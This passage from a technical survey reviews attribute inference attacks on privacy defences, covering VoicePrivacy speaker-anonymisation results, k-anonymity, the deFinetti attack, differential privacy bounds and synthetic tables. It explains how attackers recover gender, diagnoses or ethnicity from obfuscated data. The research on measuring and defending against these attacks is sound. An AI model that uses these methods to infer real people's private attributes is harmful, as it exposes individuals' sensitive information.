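| B2, signal processing without training | 4.52% | 4.71% |
| B3, synthesis from a phonetic transcript | 27.32% | 16.85% |
| B4, audio-codec language model | 30.27% | 14.33% |
| B5, compressed sound features | 34.34% | 21.28% |

The comparison is not exact, because the 2026 test also includes pairs of one man and one woman, which make up about half of the different-speaker pairs and may be easier to reject. But the better model must account for at least part of B4's drop to 14.33%. Even if the 2024 attacker had rejected every mixed pair, its false-match rate at the old threshold would only have halved to about 15%, and it would still have missed 30% of genuine matches. A lower threshold would reduce the misses but increase the false matches, so the EER would have to be above 15%. For B3 and B5, it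 is unclear from the figures how much each change contributed.

The new edition also has a multilingual track covering English, French, Spanish and German. Two of its baselines show how much intonation and timing can reveal. Both transcribe the speech and synthesise it in a new voice, but BM2 reuses information about the original pitch, loudness and durations, while BM3 estimates them from the text. The average EER is 11.81% for BM2 and 40.54% for BM3. Emotion recognition with BM3 is no better than guessing.

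BM3's EER is much lower for English (22.69%) than for the other three languages (45.66% to 47.26%), a gap its average doesn't show. Some of this gap may be due to a weaker attacker in those three languages, since the converted voices in its training data come from English audiobooks. Their EERs may therefore overstate how well BM3 protects speakers.

### One pseudo-voice or many

The first two editions required each person to have one pseudo-voice in all their recordings, different from everyone else's, so that listeners could follow who was speaking in a conversation. In 2024 the organisers switched to anonymising each recording independently, so a system may draw a new pseudo-voice for each recording or give everyone the same one. They also dropped the measure of how distinct the pseudo-voices were because they considered its use too narrow.

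Using the same pseudo-voice for all of someone's recordings makes them easy to group. If one recording reveals the speaker's name, perhaps because a colleague says it, the attacker can attach it to all the others. If each recording has a new pseudo-voice, the attacker has to link the recordings some other way.

The choice also affects how well the attacker's model trains. If each of the 921 training speakers has one pseudo-voice, the model can learn to identify speakers by their pseudo-voices instead of by traces of their original voices. Such a model will fail when the victim's recording and the enrolment recordings have different pseudo-voices. The resulting high EER would be a poor measure of how much of the original speaker remains.

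When every training recording has a new pseudo-voice, the model can't use that shortcut. It has to learn what stays the same across one person's recordings, just as attackers on randomly altered sensor data had to learn what the random changes left intact. A serious attacker would therefore vary the pseudo-voices in the training data, even when attacking a system that keeps each user's pseudo-voice fixed.

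This problem affects one of the best results from 2024, T10-2, which had an EER of 40.36% and preserved both words and emotion well. Its developers did not anonymise the training data with the same random procedure as the test data, and the organisers warn that this mismatch may have weakened the attacker and exaggerated the protection.

The 2024 rule is also open to good objections. A recorded meeting would be very hard to follow if each speaker's voice changed with every sentence. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge covers only recordings of single speakers and that its methods do not directly apply to several people talking at once.

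Scoring each recording separately can also make users look safer than they are. A company that receives recordings through a customer account knows which ones belong together, regardless of how they sound. If the scores were normally distributed and their errors independent, averaging the scores for ten recordings would reduce an EER of 30% to about 5%. The real gain would be smaller, as with pooled windows of motion data.

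### Attacking people outside the training data

In the labelled attacks on motion sensors and skeleton recordings, the people who supplied the labelled examples were usually also the targets. In the VoicePrivacy tests, by contrast, the attacker's model trains on 921 speakers, and the final test uses recordings from 40 other people. The attacker has enrolment recordings for 29 of these 40. The other 11 appear only in pairs of recordings from different speakers.

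This separation is possible because the model learns to compare two recordings instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. A low EER is therefore evidence that the attack works on people whose speech was not used to train the model. The attacker still needs an enrolment recording of a person to identify them, but it can be ordinary speech, such as a voicemail or an online video, because the attacker can anonymise it with a copy of the system.

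Keeping the two groups apart makes the attack harder, and the organisers acknowledge that a high EER may reflect a model that generalises poorly to new speakers. The baseline attacker also only averages the enrolment recordings, of which there are about 15 per person in the final test. A determined attacker could make better use of them by running each one through the system many times and fine-tuning the model on the results.

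The official test may also make the attack too easy, because the training and target recordings are all clean audiobook readings in English. An attacker might do worse on telephone calls or spontaneous speech. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a semi-informed attacker trains on anonymised audiobooks and then attacks recordings from Common Voice, a different collection. That attacker also knows roughly where each speaker lives and the size of their household, which could make up for some uncertainty about the voice.

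### Gender and accent

The challenges test whether an attacker can recognise a speaker, but a recording can also reveal facts about a speaker the attacker doesn't know. VoxGuard reports that simple attacks recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. Systems that hide identity well may therefore give no protection to a user who wants to hide their gender.

Always choosing a pseudo-voice of the opposite gender would not solve this, because a consistent swap would be as easy to reverse as the fixed rules for motion data. One team used cross-gender pseudo-voices in several of its 2024 entries.

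Several such facts together can also narrow down who is speaking. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) infer sets of attributes from original and anonymised speech and examine how unique each speaker's set is. They find that attributes inferred from anonymised speech still pose a risk, even though some are wrong.

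## Tables of grouped or randomised records

A table usually lists the private attribute in its own column. Before publishing the table, the owner can hide which value belongs to whom, add noise, or replace all the rows with artificial ones. An attacker who knows a person's age and postcode may still work out the hidden value. The attacker can often get labelled examples from the published table itself, without a leak or a copy of the obfuscator.

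### Grouping the rows

The oldest of these defences, k-anonymity, makes people's records look alike. As *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, 2006) describes it, a table has k-anonymity if each row matches at least k − 1 others in the columns that could identify someone. The six invented rows below have k = 2 once the publisher replaces the exact ages and smoking habits with the versions in the last two columns.

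| Group | Age | Smoker | Diagnosis | Age as released | Smoker as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | yes | cancer | 30–39 | yes |
| 1 | 37 | yes | flu | 30–39 | yes |
| 2 | 52 | no | flu | 50–59 | no |
| 2 | 58 | no | healthy | 50–59 | no |
| 3 | 61 | yes | cancer | 60–69 | hidden |
| 3 | 66 | no | healthy | 60–69 | hidden |

Someone who knows that a neighbour in the table is 66 can narrow the search only to two rows. This gives the neighbour little protection if both rows list the same diagnosis. If both people in their thirties had cancer, for example, an attacker would learn the diagnosis of either one without knowing which row was whose.

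Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to prevent this. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) uses a simplified version, in which no sensitive value may make up more than 1/l of any group. The six rows satisfy this with l = 2, so the publisher would expect an attacker to be at most 50% sure of anyone's diagnosis.

Both conditions cover only one release. Suppose a second clinic publishes a table in which the 66-year-old's group contains one healthy person and one with asthma. "Healthy" is the only value that appears in both clinics' groups, so it must be the 66-year-old's. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) found in experiments that k-anonymity and several of its variants are vulnerable to attacks that combine releases in this way.

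### The deFinetti attack

Replacing ages with ranges makes a table less useful. A method called Anatomy therefore publishes the exact ages and smoking habits with a group number, and lists each group's diagnoses separately. In the example, anyone could see that group 3 consists of a 61-year-old smoker and a 66-year-old non-smoker, and that one of them has cancer.

Kifer (2009), in *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti's Theorem*, showed that an attacker can do better than 50% here by learning from the other groups. Every group with cancer in its list includes a smoker, and the group without smokers has no cancer. The attack uses this pattern to calculate a probability. It is named after de Finetti's theorem, which justifies learning a population's unknown rates from the data.

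Leave age aside, and suppose that the attacker starts with no idea what share of the people with each diagnosis smoke. Every share p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If a diagnosis belongs to a smokers and b non-smokers, the probability of that pattern, averaged over all shares, is

∫₀¹ pᵃ (1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

Group 1 has only smokers, so one smoker has cancer and another has flu, regardless of which person has which disease. Likewise, group 2 has one non-smoker with flu and one healthy non-smoker. Two possibilities remain for group 3.

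- If the smoker has cancer, the table has two smokers with cancer and two healthy non-smokers. Each pattern has a probability of 2! · 0! / 3! = 1/3, and together they have 1/9.
- If the non-smoker has cancer, the people with cancer are one smoker and one non-smoker, and so are the healthy people. Each pattern has a probability of 1! · 1! / 3! = 1/6, and together they have 1/36.

Flu contributes the same factor in both cases, so the smoker is four times as likely to be the one with cancer, and the non-smoker's probability of having it falls from 50% to 20%. The same calculation gives 16% for Kifer's own example, which has twelve rows and a similar pattern.

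Real tables have too many possible arrangements to list. Kifer's program starts by randomly assigning the sensitive values in each group to its members. It estimates from this assignment how the attributes are related, reshuffles the values within each group to favour more likely combinations, and repeats this 50,000 times. He tested it on 30,162 people from Adult, a census dataset, with occupation as the sensitive attribute and four other attributes known.

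| People per group | Guessing within the group | deFinetti attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 40.6% |

The attacker had no labelled examples. With four people per group, the program gave its guess a probability of at least 80% for roughly 11% of the people. About 67% of those guesses were correct, which is lower than the program's estimated probabilities but far higher than the 25% that the grouping was meant to allow.

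Larger groups weaken the attack. Cormode extended Kifer's program and found that accuracy fell below 30% with seven people per group, the most that this dataset allows under l-diversity. Merging groups reduced it further. *Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (2012) cites these results in defence of its own grouping method, whose groups correspond to an l of at least 6. The results are reassuring about this attack, which uses a very simple model of how attributes are related, but they do not show a limit on what a better model could learn.

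### A classifier built from noisy counts

Differential privacy takes a different approach, usually by publishing statistics with random noise added. The noise has to hide whether any one person's row was in the table. For a release method M, any two tables D and D′ that differ in one row, and any set S of possible outputs, the definition requires

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11.

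Cormode asked whether an attacker could still infer individuals' sensitive values from such statistics. He used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that picks the value s with the highest

P(s) · P(t₁ | s) · P(t₂ | s) · … · P(t_m | s)

where t₁ to t_m are the facts the attacker knows about the person. Counts are enough to estimate all of these probabilities, for instance the number of married people in each occupation. One person affects only about m counts, so the noise can be small. For ε between 0.1 and 1 it was typically a one- or two-digit number, which hides an individual but barely disturbs proportions calculated from tens of thousands of people.

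The classifier worked on the Adult dataset and on a survey of 10,108 internet users. Its accuracy fell only gradually as Cormode added noise, and was still better than a trivial baseline at ε = 0.01. For marital status in Adult, the classifier gave one answer a probability above 80% for over 8,000 people, a quarter of the data. Accuracy on such confident answers reached 85% for some datasets and attributes.

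Cormode then ran the classifier on people whose rows had not contributed to the counts, and it was about as accurate. This follows from differential privacy, under which the published counts would have been nearly the same with or without any one person's row. Refusing to take part would therefore not have protected anyone from the inference.

### A breach of privacy, or knowledge about a population?

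In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and eight other specialists in differential privacy and cryptography argue that predicting a person's race from their name and where they live does not violate their privacy. They were responding to a study that made such predictions for 5.8 million voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older kind, and the study treated this as a sign of weak protection. Bun and colleagues compare the predictions to research showing that smoking causes cancer, which lets anyone who knows that a man smokes conclude that his risk is higher but does not violate his privacy. They also point out that the prediction changes when a person moves house, so it describes places and surnames rather than the person.

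Cormode relies on an older definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a release discloses something if it lets anyone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. An attacker who can confidently infer someone's private details does not care whether that person took part. In Cormode's example, no attacker would pay for a genetic study costing millions, but anyone can build a classifier from its published results. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this standard treats everything people learn from a release as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

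Dalenius compares releasing the data with not releasing it, while differential privacy compares a release that includes a person's data with one that leaves it out. A person deciding whether to join a study needs the second comparison, but a publisher deciding whether to release anything needs both, because accurate statistics about a small or vulnerable group can hurt people who never gave any data. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, treat learning about one record from other records as a possible disclosure.

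The argument that this is only science is a much weaker defence of a sensor obfuscator whose output still reveals private attributes. Cormode's attacker gives the classifier an age and an education level that they already knew, whereas an attacker on a fitness app gives it the victim's own altered recording. The rule that links recordings to gender may be general knowledge, but the attacker couldn't apply it to the victim without that recording.

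### The imputation baseline

Measuring how much a release helps an attacker requires knowing how well the attacker could guess without it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses imputation as this baseline. Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in surveys by predicting missing answers from the others. Here, the imputed value is the private value s with the highest probability P(s | q), where q is what the attacker already knows.

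These attacks targeted trained neural networks, a different kind of release from altered records. One network learned to predict surgical procedures from 50,000 Texas hospital records. The attacker knew everything except ethnicity in 10,000 of these records and tried to pick out the Hispanic patients, who made up 28%. The table shows the share of the attacker's 100 most confident picks that were correct. In the last two columns, the attacker combined imputation with information from the network.

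| Other records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With the network's answers | With the network's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained nothing measurable from the network, but access to its internal values doubled the success of an attacker with only 50. The network had learned how ethnicity relates to the other columns, and an attacker with little data could use those relationships. Access to the network's outputs alone helped much less, and the gain was mostly within the margin of error. Jayaraman and Evans also repeated earlier published attacks and found that these revealed nothing that imputation could not.

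Training the network with differential privacy at ε = 1 did not help. With 50 records, the strongest attack made correct picks 52% of the time, while the network's accuracy at its real task fell from 46% to 30%. Removing the most exposed patients from the training data also did little, and most of those patients remained exposed. The attack on internal values worked almost as well on patients outside the training data, so the leak applied to the wider population and not only to the training patients.

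The same baseline applies to an attacker with labelled obfuscated records, who gains from a released record x′ only if guesses based on both q and x′ are better than guesses based on q alone. For that, x′ must contain evidence that q does not, and the attacker must have enough labels to learn to recognise it. A fair test gives the imputation model labels for the same people. If the provider of a fitness app knows nothing about its users, the baseline on MotionSense is to answer "man" every time, which is right 58% of the time, so the 78% accuracy measured against ObscureNet's random changes is a real gain. If the provider has first names on file, imputation could be right nearly every time and the recording might add nothing.

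A weak baseline can make an attack seem more serious than it is. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy, when 98% of construction workers are men. They also revisit a 2014 attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The attack appeared to beat guessing by 22 percentage points, but its advantage fell to 3 points when compared with results for people outside the training data. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) also recommends comparing results with those for people outside the data.

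Averages can also make data look safer than it is. After critics showed that guessing the majority value did as well as an early attack on the 2010 US census, the Census Bureau revised its analysis and found that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. Francis and Wagner therefore score attacks on the people about whom the attacker is most confident. In their experiments, this measure rated as risky over 25% of the attacks that an earlier measure had rated as safe.

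### A limit on every attacker

All the attack results so far are lower bounds on what the best possible attacker could learn. Local differential privacy gives an upper bound. Here each person's device adds the randomness before anything leaves it. Applied to a single attribute, the definition requires that for every possible release x′ and any two values s and s′

P(x′ | s) ≤ e^ε · P(x′ | s′)

Randomised response is the simplest way to do this for a two-valued attribute. The device reports the true value with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite value otherwise. If the attribute is sex, a woman's device is exactly e^ε times as likely as a man's to report "woman".

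Bayes' rule shows what an attacker can conclude from any release that meets the definition:

P(woman | x′) / P(man | x′) = [ P(x′ | woman) / P(x′ | man) ] · [ P(woman) / P(man) ]

If men and women are equally common, the last factor is 1. The one before it is at most e^ε, so the odds are too, and

P(woman | x′) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same holds for "man". The best attacker's accuracy is an average of such probabilities, so it cannot exceed this figure, which is 73.1% at ε = 1. Labelled examples help an attacker estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule, but the bound holds even for an attacker who knows them exactly, so neither a better network nor more labels can raise it.

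The limit rises quickly with ε. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) note in *SoK* that at ε = ln 9 (about 2.2), randomised response reports the true value of a sensitive bit 90% of the time. An attacker whose starting odds are uneven can also become more certain than the formula implies. If 14 of 24 people are men, a release with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's probability that a given person in the group is a man from 58% to 79%.

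### Repeated releases and correlated columns

If a device answers the same question n times with fresh randomness, the attacker can multiply the n ratios. Their product can be as large as e^(nε), and the limit becomes

e^(nε) / (1 + e^(nε))

| ε per release | 1 release | 5 releases | 25 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

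These are worst cases, which occur when all the answers agree. An attacker who takes a majority vote over randomised responses at ε = 1 is right 87.6% of the time after five answers and 99.3% after 25. A device can prevent this by randomising its answer once and reusing the result.

Correlated columns have a similar effect. Suppose a table contains gender and a second column that matches it for 90% of people, and the publisher randomises each separately at ε = 1. The second column is then weaker evidence of gender than the gender column, with a likelihood ratio of 2.17 instead of 2.72, but when the two agree an attacker can be 85.5% sure of the person's gender. If the publisher randomises only gender, the attacker can be 96% sure when they agree. The 73.1% limit therefore holds only if the guarantee covers everything released about the person, including columns that nobody thinks of as private.

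### Why the guarantee is awkward for sensor data

None of the motion obfuscators has such a proof. A developer can reasonably object that local differential privacy, applied to a whole recording, hides too much, because it makes any two recordings hard to tell apart, even one of walking and one of jogging. With four equally common activities, the same reasoning limits the app's accuracy to e^ε / (e^ε + 3), which is 47.5% at ε = 1. For the app to reach 95%, ε must be at least 4.04, and an attacker could then infer gender with up to 98.3% accuracy.

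The objection is much weaker if the guarantee covers only the private attribute. The simple alternative to PASS releases a random stored window of the activity the phone infers, so it can reveal gender only through that activity. If the phone inferred no activity more than 1.2 times as often for one gender as for the other, ε would be ln 1.2, or 0.18. With equal numbers of men and women, nobody could then infer gender from a single window with more than 54.5% accuracy. As with PASS, the app would lose step counts and gait.

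Guarantees are much harder to provide for obfuscators that keep more of the movement. Their developers would have to prove how likely every possible window is for men and for women. There is no practical way to do this for a trained network, so the lack of a suitable guarantee is a real obstacle for them.

The other difficulty is the number of releases. An hour of movement in MotionSense has 18,000 windows, so keeping the total at ε = 1 with fresh randomness would leave each window an ε of about 0.00006. Evidence also accumulates across windows from an obfuscator supported only by test results, and its users have no figure for how much, so this difficulty is hardly a reason to do without a guarantee.

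### Synthetic tables

A publisher can also train a generator on the real table and release synthetic rows. Each row still includes a sensitive value, so the attacker can use the rows as labelled examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a simple attack that finds the synthetic row closest to what the attacker knows about a person and copies its sensitive value. Attackers can also train a classifier on the synthetic rows.

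Golob and colleagues ran 14 attacks against 13 ways of producing such tables, on five datasets. In one experiment, the attacker knew everything the Adult dataset records about each person except whether their income was high or low. The table gives the average score of three attacks, first for people whose rows the publisher used and then for others from the same population. The score counts both income groups equally, so guessing gives 50%.

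| Method | People in the data | Other people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression, a form of k-anonymity | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4% | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, a statistical generator | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| MST with ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| MST with ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | 1.0 |

The difference measures how much privacy a person lost by being in the data. For Synthpop it is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the attacker's success came from knowledge about the population. TabDDPM revealed about as much as Synthpop about people outside the data, but far more about the people it was trained on. Cell suppression did worst because it deletes rows with rare combinations of values and publishes the rest unchanged, so an attacker can look up the people who remain.

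MST, a differentially private generator, leaked little to the attacker even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Across six such generators on Adult, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by only −0.9 to 3.4 points. Golob and colleagues attribute this plateau to the generators being able to represent only limited patterns. At ε = 10, the limit derived above would be 99.995%, so any protection at that level comes from this limitation. A more expressive generator with the same ε might well leak more.

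*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) studies generators that build each synthetic row by combining a few similar real ones. It compares an attacker who has the synthetic table with one who has real records of other people from the same population, a demanding form of the imputation baseline. With SMOTE, the attacker who had the synthetic table did better on almost every column in every dataset. Avatar was slightly less vulnerable than SMOTE. With Simulant, the attacker who had other people's records did better on most columns.

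The risk also differs between racial groups. Golob and colleagues attacked TabDDPM's synthetic version of the Adult dataset and measured the results with a score that gives extra weight to rare values. The score averaged 8.4% for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 1.2% for white people. The first group makes up 1.1% of the data, and few synthetic rows resemble any of its members, so a close match probably points to one real person. Cell suppression reversed the pattern, with averages of 4.1% for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 29.8% for white people, because it had deleted many of the rarer rows.
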